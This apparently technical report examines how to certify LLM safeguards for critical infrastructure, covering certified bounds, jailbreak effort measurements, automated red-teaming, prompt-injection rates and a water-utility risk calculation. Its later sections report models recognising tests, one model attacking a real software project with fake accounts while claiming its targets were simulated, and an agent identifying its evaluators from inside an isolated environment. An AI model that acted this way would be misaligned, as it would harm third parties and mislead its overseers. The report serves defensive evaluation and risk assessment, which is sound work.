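For a single prompt, Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and add up their exact probabilities. The sum is a proven lower bound on the true probability of harm. It can prove that a prompt is dangerous, but a low result doesn't prove that the prompt is safe.

*BEAVER* (2025) also computes guaranteed bounds for each sampled prompt, then uses the sample to draw statistical conclusions about the whole distribution. In one privacy test, it found with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of adversarial prompts were risky for each of five models. The worst prompt outside the sample remains unknown.

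Certified robustness extends a proof from one input to all inputs near it. Randomised smoothing, a leading method for images, works in four steps:

1. Make many copies of an image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy.
2. Have the model classify every copy.
3. Return the answer that wins the most votes.
4. Calculate from the winner's share how far anyone could alter the original image without changing the result.

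The method works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. If the winning answer's share of the votes, *P*, is above one half and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(*P*) can alter the result. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and *P* = 0.99, the protected distance is about 0.58, measured across all the pixels together. The worst-case guarantee covers every change within that distance, apart from a small chance that the estimate of *P* from the sampled votes is wrong.

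This kind of noise cannot be added to words, because "open" cannot be moved 1 percent closer to "close" the way a pixel can be made 1 percent brighter. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes this as the main obstacle to moving the method from images to language, and proposes deleting parts of the text at random instead.

SmoothLLM, an earlier adaptation described in Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), makes altered copies of a prompt and combines the model's answers. Its original certificate was based on the assumption that an attack always fails once enough characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) uses a weaker assumption, under which an altered attack may still work with a small probability.

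The certificate's value depends on that probability. Suppose a system makes ten altered copies and an attack gets through if it works on at least six. An attack with a 20 percent chance of working on each copy gets through about 0.6 percent of the time, while one with a 90 percent chance gets through 99.8 percent of the time. Someone has to estimate the probability from known attacks, and a new attack may work on altered copies much more often.

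The distance between two texts is also a poor measure of danger. Inserting "not" into a maintenance instruction adds only three letters but reverses the meaning. A planted notice may share no sentence with any notice the testers certified. Smoothing therefore has the same limit as the proofs in ISO/IEC 24029-2, and suits a dosing model better than an assistant that reads text.

### Limits on what a model can output

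A different approach gives a guarantee for every possible prompt by restricting the answers. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) pairs a general language model with a small guide model trained only on permitted material, such as medical questions and answers. The guide model never receives the user's prompt, so an attacker can't influence it.

The general model proposes an answer, and the system compares how probable that answer is under each model. It rejects an answer that the general model finds far more probable than the guide does. After *T* rejections, the system declines to answer. For any prompt *x* and any particular answer *y*, this gives:

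probability of *y* given *x* ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *T* × *G*(*y*)

*G*(*y*) is the guide's probability for the answer *y*, *N* is the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and *k* sets how strict the comparison is. The system accepts *y* only if the general model's probability for it is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*), and it makes at most *T* tries, so the probability that it returns *y* is at most *T* × 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). This bound does not depend on the prompt *x*, so it holds for any prompt an attacker could write.

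The guarantee covers one exact answer at a time, but an attacker would accept any wording that conveys the same forbidden content. If ten million wordings each have a probability of up to one in a billion, their combined probability could reach 1 percent. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate the total over all forbidden answers, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe the forbidden set precisely. In practice, they check the bound on a finite sample of unwanted answers.

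The method is better at keeping a model on its subject than at making it safe within that subject. It could stop a water utility's assistant from explaining how to commit tax fraud. But an instruction to raise the chlorine dose is ordinary language at a water plant, so the guide would assign it a fairly high probability, and the system might accept it when the dose should not be raised.

### Vassilev's theorem

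Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every attack. His proof, which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result from 1931 about the limits of what a fixed set of mathematical rules can prove. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, begins with these definitions:

- A policy Π specifies which prompts an AI system should block.
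- Γ is the set of all prompts that the policy forbids.
- A checker *C*(*T*, *p*) returns 1 only if statement *T* is true and *p* is a proof of *T* that the checker can verify. It represents the guardrails.

The theorem states that for any checker there is a true statement *T* that it can never confirm, whatever proof it is given. The argument has five steps.

1. Γ is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text.
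2. Choose a number *n*, and let *T* be the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. *T* is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, in order of length. It stops when the checker confirms *T* for some *x*, and outputs that *x*.
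4. This program is short. It contains the number *n* only once, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. If *n* is a million, writing it takes 20 bits.
5. If the program ever stopped, a program much shorter than *n* bits would have output a prompt that no such program can output. That is a contradiction, so the program never stops. The checker therefore never confirms *T* for any forbidden prompt, although *T* is true for infinitely many.

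Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. NIST presents the result the same way in its June 2026 announcement of the proof.

The proof doesn't fully support its last step. The statement that the checker can't confirm is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that would print it. A filter that blocks everything is finite and has no bypass, although it makes the system useless. The conclusion therefore holds only if the system must also accept a wide range of legitimate requests. Vassilev's informal argument about ambiguity is more persuasive on this point. People can express the same intention in endless ways, and the same sentence can be harmless or harmful depending on the context.

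Even if a bypass always exists, the theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to find. Vassilev points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding one. The shortest bypass might take an afternoon to find in one model and take a government team ten years to find in another. A gate that required proof that no bypass exists would reject every general-purpose language model. But the worst-case formula covers only inputs in *S*(*B*), the ones an attacker can find on a stated budget, and the theorem doesn't rule out a gate based on that formula.

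### Interfaces with a few fixed commands

The theorem matters little for an interface that accepts only a short list of inputs. Suppose an operator can press one of 12 buttons, each with three settings. Engineers can examine all 36 possible inputs. A short program can print any of them, so the statement *T* is false for all 36 once *n* is large enough for the argument to work, and the checker correctly does not confirm it. Vassilev's version of the theorem for finite systems covers this case, where it holds trivially and implies no bypass.

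Real language models also accept a finite number of inputs, because their context windows (the text they can read at once) have a maximum length. There are far too many inputs to test them all, so having a finite number helps only when that number is small. Testing sequences of inputs quickly increases the number of cases. With 36 inputs, there are about 60 million sequences of five, which a simulator might be able to test, but nearly 4 quadrillion sequences of ten. Engineers can avoid much of this testing if the equipment returns to a known safe state between commands.

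It also matters whether the fixed list restricts the model's inputs or its outputs. If the model reads suppliers' notices but can issue only 36 commands, an attacker can still write anything in a notice and may hijack the model. Like an interlock, the list then limits the damage but doesn't make the model more robust.

### Continuous testing and its cost

For systems that must accept free text, NIST recommends that red teams keep searching for new attacks, that developers keep updating the guardrails, and that operators limit the impact of a successful attack and recover quickly. The goal is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. This fits the worst-case formula well because each repaired weakness removes some inputs from *S*(*B*).

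But every update also weakens the statistical evidence gathered before it. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that engineers can regain confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time without failure. If a vendor updates its filter every week, 30 million clean tests of last week's version don't establish the same bound for this week's. A regulator could require the vendor to repeat the automated tests after each update, which takes days, but it could not have ten expert teams spend another month on every version.

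## What safeguard tests have shown about attacker effort

No test can cover every input an attacker might try, so testers of AI safeguards often report how much work it took to get past them. For example, an expert might need seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, which is one method that works on most questions in a field. These results suit a robustness gate better than an attack success rate because a regulator can compare them directly with an attacker budget. But the measured effort depends on the tester as well as the system, and it can be out of date within months.

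### Expert hours in British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published safeguard tests since 2024. In the first tests, four language models gave harmful answers in 90 to 100 percent of cases when researchers tried the same basic attacks five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

By the end of 2025, some models took far more work to jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed for certain kinds of malicious request. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. The institute's red team, which Davies leads, has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. The 40-fold figure describes only one pair of models, and protection still varies between companies, so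 a buyer can't assume that every developer improved at that pace.

Protection also varies by subject. In the institute's tests, testers needed 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Developers have concentrated their safeguards on weapons, so a grid operator can't assume that other kinds of misuse would also take 5 hours.

Buying a more capable model does not ensure better resistance to jailbreaks. General ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance between models (R² = 0.097), and Davies attributes the gains in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. This is a problem for a utility that wants to run a model on site so that it keeps working when the internet connection fails.

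In 2026 the red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is close to the seven hours from 2025, but the model was different and perhaps the kind of request was too, so the comparison doesn't show whether safeguards have stopped improving. Both times are shorter than a working day, which might deter a curious laboratory employee but would hardly slow down a criminal group.

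Experts also find more in an hour of testing when they have more access to the system. Anthropic gave British and American government testers early versions of its safeguards and several configurations of its models, including completely unprotected ones. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that this access let them find more sophisticated weaknesses. A requirement for 100 hours of testing that doesn't specify access could therefore result in a much weaker test than intended.

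### Bounties on Anthropic's weapons filters

Anthropic's earliest results for its weapons filters come from people it invited to break them. In one study, 405 testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version. None found a universal jailbreak that got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's on most of the test questions.

In a public challenge in early 2025, by contrast, four teams won rewards for getting answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 conversations and $55,000 in rewards. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline universal jailbreak, and two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic estimates that success took at least 33 hours, with an average of 50 hours.

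Four complete successes in 300,000 conversations is an average of one in 75,000, but that average means little once someone publishes a universal jailbreak. The share of people who succeeded is uncertain because HackerOne describes the 339 people counted as everyone who took part, whereas Anthropic describes them as people who had already got past the filters on the first question.

Unlike a real weapon maker, participants had a grading program that told them how good each answer was. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Their answers averaged about 4.8 points across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for an unprotected model. However, most participants probably moved on as soon as an answer passed, so the gap may be a poor measure of how much detail they could have obtained with more work.

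Anthropic also set up a standing bounty of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks of its weapons filters. If finding one takes a skilled person 50 hours, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. A bounty is useful to a regulator because it puts a price on the effort and continues after the approval. An unclaimed reward could mean that the filters are strong, or that people who find jailbreaks are selling them for more elsewhere. The second possibility is one reason Anthropic pays contractors to watch black markets.

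### The same filters under automated attack

In 2026 Anthropic compared human bounty hunters with Anvil, an automated red-teaming system built on Claude. Anvil runs many attacks in parallel and adjusts them based on the responses. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reported the main result in October. The details below come from *Anthropic新AI红客来了！* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 of the technical post Anthropic published in November.

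Anvil attacked three generations of biology filters, using the same eight questions as the human testers. In 23 of the 24 comparisons, it found a more severe jailbreak than people had, and in the other it found an equally severe one. This took 24 to 48 hours. In one of the human campaigns, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a highly severe jailbreak for one question and weaker ones for three others.

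If a regulator had approved any filter that withstood 400 hours of expert attack on at least seven of the eight questions, the filters in that campaign would have passed. Once Anvil was available, the same filters would very probably have failed within two days. Passing would therefore have depended as much on the testers' ability to attack the filters as on the filters' strength.

Anthropic found similar gaps for safeguards that prevent misuse for hacking and for those that stop users from extracting the model's hidden reasoning, the working notes it writes before it answers.

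| Safeguard | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biology filters | Severe jailbreak for 1 of 8 questions in 430 hours | More severe in 23 of 24 comparisons, equal in 1 |
| Hacking safeguards | 2 successes that met Anthropic's definition, in 22 combinations of task and model | Success in all 24 combinations, the first in each after 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Protection of hidden reasoning | First serious leak after about 102,200 requests | First serious leak after 435 requests |

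The comparison has limits. Anthropic built Anvil and the filters and chose how to score the results. Anvil runs many attacks at once, so two days of its work aren't equivalent to two days of one person's. Researchers can also give it starting strategies, so some of its success may depend on what people found earlier. But its biology jailbreaks were more severe on average even when both sides had made the same number of requests, so volume alone doesn't explain the result.

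Human testers remain useful even though Anvil is the stronger tester. Anthropic sorted samples of biology attacks by people and Anvil into 54 strategies. Both used 30 of them, only people used 18, and only Anvil used 6. Anvil missed a third of the strategies in the sample, although the ones only people used tended to score lower. A gate that relied entirely on either kind of tester would leave some known approaches untried.

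The choice of automated tool matters just as much. On 124 hacking tasks, Anthropic's previous best system succeeded on 75 and Anvil on 118, with similar budgets. A regulator using the older tool would have recorded 49 tasks as safe, compared with six using the newer one.

The definition of success also affects the results. The human experts in the hacking test reported 11 successes, but Anthropic rejected nine because the protected model hadn't carried out every step itself. This rule makes sense for measuring one model's safeguards, but an attacker doesn't have to follow it, so a regulator concerned with harm to a power grid might count all 11.

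### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The easiest way to test a safeguard is to replay a fixed list of known attacks. Anthropic tested its hidden-reasoning filters this way, and also against Anvil, an attacker that adapted to each version. As the filters improved, the share of fixed attacks that got through fell nearly 80-fold, from 31.5 percent to 0.4 percent. But the number of requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions produced a serious leak only about tripled, from 2,631 to 9,003 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Fable 5.1.

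Other defences have fared worse. In 2025, researchers from several AI companies and universities adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Some evidence suggests that safeguards that do better in tests also protect better in use. In real customer traffic, the success rate for extracting hidden reasoning fell from 18.6 to 8.1 percent on Opus 5, and from 33.8 percent to zero on Fable 5.1. Anthropic made other improvements at the same time, so it doesn't credit the whole decline to Anvil. But few developers have published comparisons of laboratory results with real attacks, and a regulator choosing a test would want many more.

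智东西 also reports that the hacking safeguards increased the number of messages an attack required. Anvil completed most tasks in 100 to 1,000 messages without them and needed 1,000 to 10,000 with them. The largest increase was 28-fold. This ratio separates the safeguard's contribution from the difficulty of the task. If the ratio is low, a buyer can tell that the safeguard adds little, even if the task itself takes a long time.

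### Prompt injection and the number of attempts

Most of these tests concern misuse. For hijacking, the best public results measure attacker effort in attempts rather than hours. An outsider who plants instructions may not be present to refine them, but can often plant many.

Gray Swan, which runs AI security contests, held a large public one for AI agents in 2025, with a prize pool of $171,800. UK AISI staff reviewed disputed results by hand. The organisers counted 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents, of which more than 60,000 succeeded, or a little over 3 percent. Yet when they turned the strongest attacks into a standard test, nearly every agent broke most of its rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

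Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the test report released with the model in February 2026, shows the same effect for a single model. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning and no additional safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded even after 200 attempts.

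Developers have since replaced these models, so the exact rates are a poor guide to agents on sale in December 2026. The way success rose with repeated attempts is more likely to hold for newer agents. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, an attacker would reach 79 percent after eight attempts, since 1 − 0.822⁸ ≈ 0.79. The measured rate rose far more slowly, probably because some scenarios were easy to attack while attacks on others kept failing. Testers therefore have to measure the rate at 200 attempts, because they cannot calculate it from the rate at one.

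A gate would need to specify a number of attack attempts that fits the site. A malicious supplier who sends a water plant one notice a month gets 12 attempts a year. If the plant's assistant also reads email from the public, an attacker could make 200 attempts in an afternoon. Results also have to come from testing the integration itself, because attacks on the same model went from never succeeding to succeeding in a large majority of cases when testers changed what the model read and how it acted.

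### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts how a model will behave in a control room only if the model behaves the same way in both settings, which has become doubtful for the most capable models. In 96 percent of episodes in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings of December 2. The underlying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

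A model can consider that it may be in a test without changing what it does, so it matters how much that awareness influences its choices. Anthropic's investigators examined models' internal activity during automated audits, and a judge scored this influence. The judge scored awareness as shaping a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

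After Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a British test in July, newer Claude models behaved better in replays of the scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the test.

Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often justified its attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test. An assistant that ignores a planted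 notice because the water plant in the test looks fake might still obey the same notice at a real plant.

Hiding a test from the model being tested is difficult. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its isolated environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite initial countermeasures. Utilities have one advantage, because they can test an assistant on a copy of the real control room with real past records. They can also rely more on interlocks, which work the same way whether or not the model treats the situation as a test.

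### How quickly results lapse

Anthropic expected the evidence in its May 2025 report on its weapons filters to become outdated, and committed to reassessing the safeguards at least once a year. It also listed changes that would require another assessment before release: a new or significantly different model, an existing model in a new product, and a new form of access that makes safeguards harder to enforce, such as letting customers train the model further. A utility that lets its AI assistant read email for the first time has made a comparable change, even if the vendor has changed nothing.

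In February 2026, nine months after Anthropic activated those filters, UK AISI announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Estimates of attacker effort based on how long people need to find a jailbreak by hand may no longer hold once attackers can automate the search.

Anvil gives a rough idea of how soon outsiders could have similar tools. Its success rate generally rises with the ability of the Claude model that runs it. Anthropic's public safeguards currently prevent most people from copying the approach with Claude. They blocked 97 percent of sessions when Anthropic switched them on for the attacking model. But attackers can use open-weight models, which don't have those safeguards. UK AISI found in 2026 that leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Hacking and finding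 jailbreaks are different skills, but a test result that assumes attackers have no such tool could plausibly be out of date within a year.

Defenders can also respond quickly. In one experiment, Anthropic retrained a filter on variations of attacks from the first half of a set of red-teaming data. The success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, and building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes. Retraining also raised the false alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. An old test result can therefore understate a system's current strength, but only a new test can show whether it does.

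Sometimes a test result no longer applies because someone has left the safeguard off. Anthropic introduced its biology filters in May 2025, but they did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Those conversations required no jailbreak, and red-teaming the protected version would not have revealed the gap. An inspector at a plant would have to check that the filter is running on every route to the model, including those that staff and maintenance contractors use.

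Published evidence is also somewhat old when it appears. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers events up to July 15. A utility that relied on the report in early December would have evidence nearly five months old, and Anthropic has released several models since.

### Claims that a test can support

In one campaign, two outside teams used more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests to test Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 and did not find a universal jailbreak for hacking. This is valuable evidence, but a certificate could easily overstate it. The table separates claims that such results can support from stronger claims they can't.

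| Claim | Does the test support it? |
|---|---|
| A skilled person can break this version in 50 hours | Yes, if someone has done it |
| Two expert teams failed to find a universal jailbreak in 225 hours | Yes, for the version, access and methods in that test |
| The new filter takes three times as much effort to defeat as the old one | Yes, for the attacker that faced both |
| Every attacker will need more than 225 hours | No, because a better method may exist |
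| The safeguards will still hold after the next update | No, unless testers repeat the work |
| Attackers will succeed less than once in ten years | No, because the test doesn't measure how many people will try |

A regulator can still require a minimum effort if it defines this as the least effort that specified testers needed to bypass the safeguards by a specified date. A system whose safeguards were bypassed in 10 minutes would clearly fail a 40-hour requirement. If a system passed, its operator could rely on that result only against attackers no better equipped than the testers, and only while the model, its connections and the available attack tools stayed roughly the same.

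## How a level could be set: a worked example

A test result that is good enough for an assistant that drafts reports may be far too weak for one that changes chlorine doses, so the required level has to come from the harm possible at the site. Published guidance covers part of the process. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they assume, list the safeguards, gather evidence with help from third parties, plan regular reassessments, and then judge whether all this is sufficient. AISI wrote these steps for misuse of a developer's model, and each developer still has to decide what counts as sufficient. For an integration, the process could have eight steps:

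1. Rank the physical consequences that the connection could have.
2. Fix the level of connection.
3. Name the attacker and the attacker budget.
4. Define failure as a harmful action completed, not a harmful text produced.
5. Choose a tolerable yearly rate of failure.
6. Divide that rate between the model and the barriers around it.
7. Test the model against its share.
8. Set a date on which the approval expires.

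### A water utility

Suppose a water utility with 20,000 customers wants to connect an LLM assistant that reads sensor data, suppliers' notices and email from the public, and proposes changes to the chlorine dose. All figures about this utility are illustrative.

Attacks on American water systems in July 2026 illustrate the less severe harms, although neither official alert about them mentions AI models. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the alert from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, reports flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. CISA's alert (2026) also reports boil-water notices and sustained manual operation. The utility ranks all of these below a chlorine dose that injures people, and sets its limit for that injury.

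The assistant prepares each change, an operator approves it, and an interlock checks it against limits on the dose and its rate of change. Only limits enforced outside the model count as barriers. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) describes a research prototype for water treatment in which a language model's prompt lists prohibited actions, and a fixed output format restricts its proposals to quantities such as how much to drain a tank and for how long. The list is not a barrier, because a hijacked model may not follow its prompt. The output format can be a barrier if ordinary software enforces it.

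The utility assumes that its attacker is a criminal group that can send notices and emails but has no insider and no account on the network. It also assumes 1,000 attempts a year, though public figures offer little help in estimating this number. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* counts systems rather than attempts, and one group could send a single utility 1,000 deceptive emails in a day. The number of attempts will probably grow because AI is making utilities easier to attack (Sabin, 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*).

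The utility can adapt its definition of failure from *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents attack a simulated water plant. In one task, the agent succeeds only if it raises the water level above 85 percent and keeps it there for at least 30 seconds. The utility similarly counts a failure only when a proposed change, run in a simulator, keeps chlorine outside safe limits for ten minutes, regardless of how alarming or polite the assistant's wording is.

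The utility decides to tolerate one harmful event in 10,000 years. The yearly rate of harm is:

*R* = *N* × *m* × *h* × *i*

*N* is the number of attacks a year, and *m* is the probability that an attack makes the model propose a harmful change. *h* is the probability that the operator approves such a proposal, and *i* is the probability that the interlock then fails to stop it. With *N* = 1,000 and *R* = 1 in 10,000, each attack must have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of succeeding. If the operator misses 1 harmful proposal in 10 and the interlock misses 1 in 1,000, the model must fail in at most 1 of every 1,000 attacks.

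On average, one attack a year gets the model to make a harmful proposal. The operator approves such a proposal about once in ten years, and the interlock fails to stop one approved proposal in 1,000. By the 3/*n* rule, about 3,000 tests without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that no more than one attack in 1,000 succeeds against the model.

### Figures for the barriers

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, also uses 1 in 10 as the typical chance that an operator fails to act correctly in a well-designed system. The lowest figure it accepts is 1 in 100, for plants that have taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a plant that claims an alarm and its operator cut risk by more than a factor of ten must treat them as a full safety system, which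 has to meet stricter standards.

The interlock's failure probability depends on how often engineers test it. If hidden faults appear at a rate of λ per year and engineers test every *T* years, the interlock is broken for about λ*T*/2 of the time. With one hidden fault every 500 years and a yearly test, that is 1 in 1,000. If the utility tests every two years instead, the probability doubles, and the model's failure rate has to halve to compensate.

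This calculation covers only the case where the interlock has broken. An attacker who finds a harmful sequence of commands that a working interlock permits will get past it every time. The utility can therefore use the 1 in 1,000 figure only if its engineers have shown that no permitted sequence can produce a harmful dose.

### An operator who trusts the model

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the barriers fail independently. A 2016 presentation by HSL, HSE's laboratory, identifies this assumption as a limitation of layer-of-protection analysis, a common method for combining such figures. The same operator often both runs the process and protects it, so those layers are not independent. The problem is worse here because a hijacked model can write the explanation that the operator reads before approving the change.

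Specialists in human error have a way to estimate the effect. Yang and Park, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, describe a technique that grades how far one failure makes the next more likely, from zero to complete dependence. For a basic error rate *P*, its equations give (1 + 19*P*)/20 at low dependence, (1 + 6*P*)/7 at moderate, (1 + *P*)/2 at high and 1 at complete. The technique deals with successive human actions, so applying it to a person who follows a model is an extension. With *P* = 1 in 10, the utility gets these results:

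| Dependence | Harmful proposals the operator approves | Model may fail once in | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 1,000 attacks | 3,000 |
| Low | 14.5% | 1,450 | 4,350 |
| Moderate | 23% | 2,290 | 6,860 |
| High | 55% | 5,500 | 16,500 |
| Complete | 100% | 10,000 | 30,000 |

If a hijacked model always persuades the operator, the model's failure rate must be ten times lower than in the original calculation, and the utility needs ten times as many tests. If the attacker has also found a harmful sequence that the interlock permits, the model must achieve a failure rate of one in ten million by itself, which would take 30 million tests to demonstrate.

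A utility shouldn't use its operators' everyday acceptance rate to measure *h*. Staff at a wastewater plant in Pima County, Arizona, accepted 90 percent of an AI system's recommendations for running the plant's air blowers, according to Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*. Most of those recommendations may have been good, so the figure doesn't show how many bad ones the staff would have caught. The utility could measure that directly by planting bad recommendations in a simulator.

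A utility can also use HSE's figures to judge when to stop demanding more from the model. For a control system that isn't built as a safety system, HSE accepts no claim better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. In the original calculation the assistant makes one harmful proposal a year, well within what an ordinary control system may claim. With complete dependence it is allowed only one every ten years, which is close to the limit. HSE's figure covers ordinary faults rather than attacks, but the same principle applies. A utility that needs a much better model than this is using it as a safety device, and should strengthen the interlock instead.

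Some attacks affect several barriers at once. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) proposes tracing a failure from the sensors through the agent's decision to the physical action, checking each layer for faults such as corrupted, delayed, missing or replayed data. At the utility, this would show that a false chlorine reading could mislead the assistant, the operator and the interlock together if all three use the same sensor. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that researchers are producing safety mechanisms for agents faster than the theory needed to combine and certify them. The utility's multiplication is therefore a planning tool, and an assessor should check every path that skips a barrier.

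### Testing and expiry

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to test first on infrastructure built for testing, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in the live plant. If each simulated attack takes a minute, running 3,000 on one simulator takes 50 hours, and running 30,000 takes about three weeks.

These counts are minimums, because an adaptive attacker soon switches to kinds of attack that the test did not include. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that misuse evaluations work only if the evaluators are better than attackers at finding ways to exploit a system. The utility should therefore add a campaign in which experts get the full assumed budget of 1,000 attempts and change their approach after each failure.

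One successful attack in testing matters more than one failure would in ordinary reliability work, because an attacker who finds it can repeat it. The vendor should therefore fix the weakness and run the tests again, even though about 4,740 tests with one successful attack statistically support the same limit as 3,000 with none.

The utility sets the approval to expire after six months. It also records suspected attacks, because the calculation holds only for about 1,000 a year. At 10,000 a year, the model would have to fail a tenth as often per attack, even if nothing at the plant had changed.

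### An automated chemistry laboratory

The same steps lead to different requirements in a laboratory where an AI agent plans reactions and robots carry them out. The worst consequence might be a toxic release in the building, or someone taking away a hazardous substance. The agent acts within fixed limits, so nobody approves each movement. Outsiders could try to hijack the agent, as at the water utility, but the laboratory also has to consider a chemist who is authorised to use the agent, has months to work, and knows the limits that the robots enforce.

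Some of the barriers don't work if the chemist is the attacker. Approval gives no protection when the chemist approves the run, so someone with no stake in the experiment should release hazardous reagents. Limits that users can edit give no protection either. The chemist could also follow the agent's instructions elsewhere, so the laboratory has to count a usable answer to a harmful request as a failure, even if the robots have done nothing.

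An attack success rate is hard to use here, because nobody knows how many chemists will try. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, start instead from the effort that safeguards add. In simplified form, their estimate of yearly harm is:

risk = *a* × *D* × average of *p*(*t*)

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The average is over how long different people are willing to spend. Red-teamers measure how long it takes to get each harmful request past the safeguards, and the developer adds that to the time an attempt takes. If a person needs 20 days with an unprotected model and the safeguards add 30, they have to spend 50 days to have the same chance of success. The developer then subtracts the risk that would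 exist without the AI system and compares the difference with a threshold.

Clymer and colleagues built their example around a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. A chemist already has training, reagents and equipment, so the laboratory would need different estimates for every term. They describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and say such a case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm.

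Their timetable wouldn't suit the laboratory either. In one simulation, risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so the developer had time to correct the problem within a month. A chemist with the right materials might need only one night to cause harm, so the laboratory should be able to stop the robots within minutes and review unusual requests the same day.

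### When nobody can agree on a rate

The water utility's tolerable rate of one event in 10,000 years was a choice, and the rest of the calculation depends on it. The nearest precedents are limits on each person's yearly risk of death from hazardous industries. Risktec, a risk consultancy, gives the usual maximum as 1 in 10,000 for the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers, and it gives 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both.

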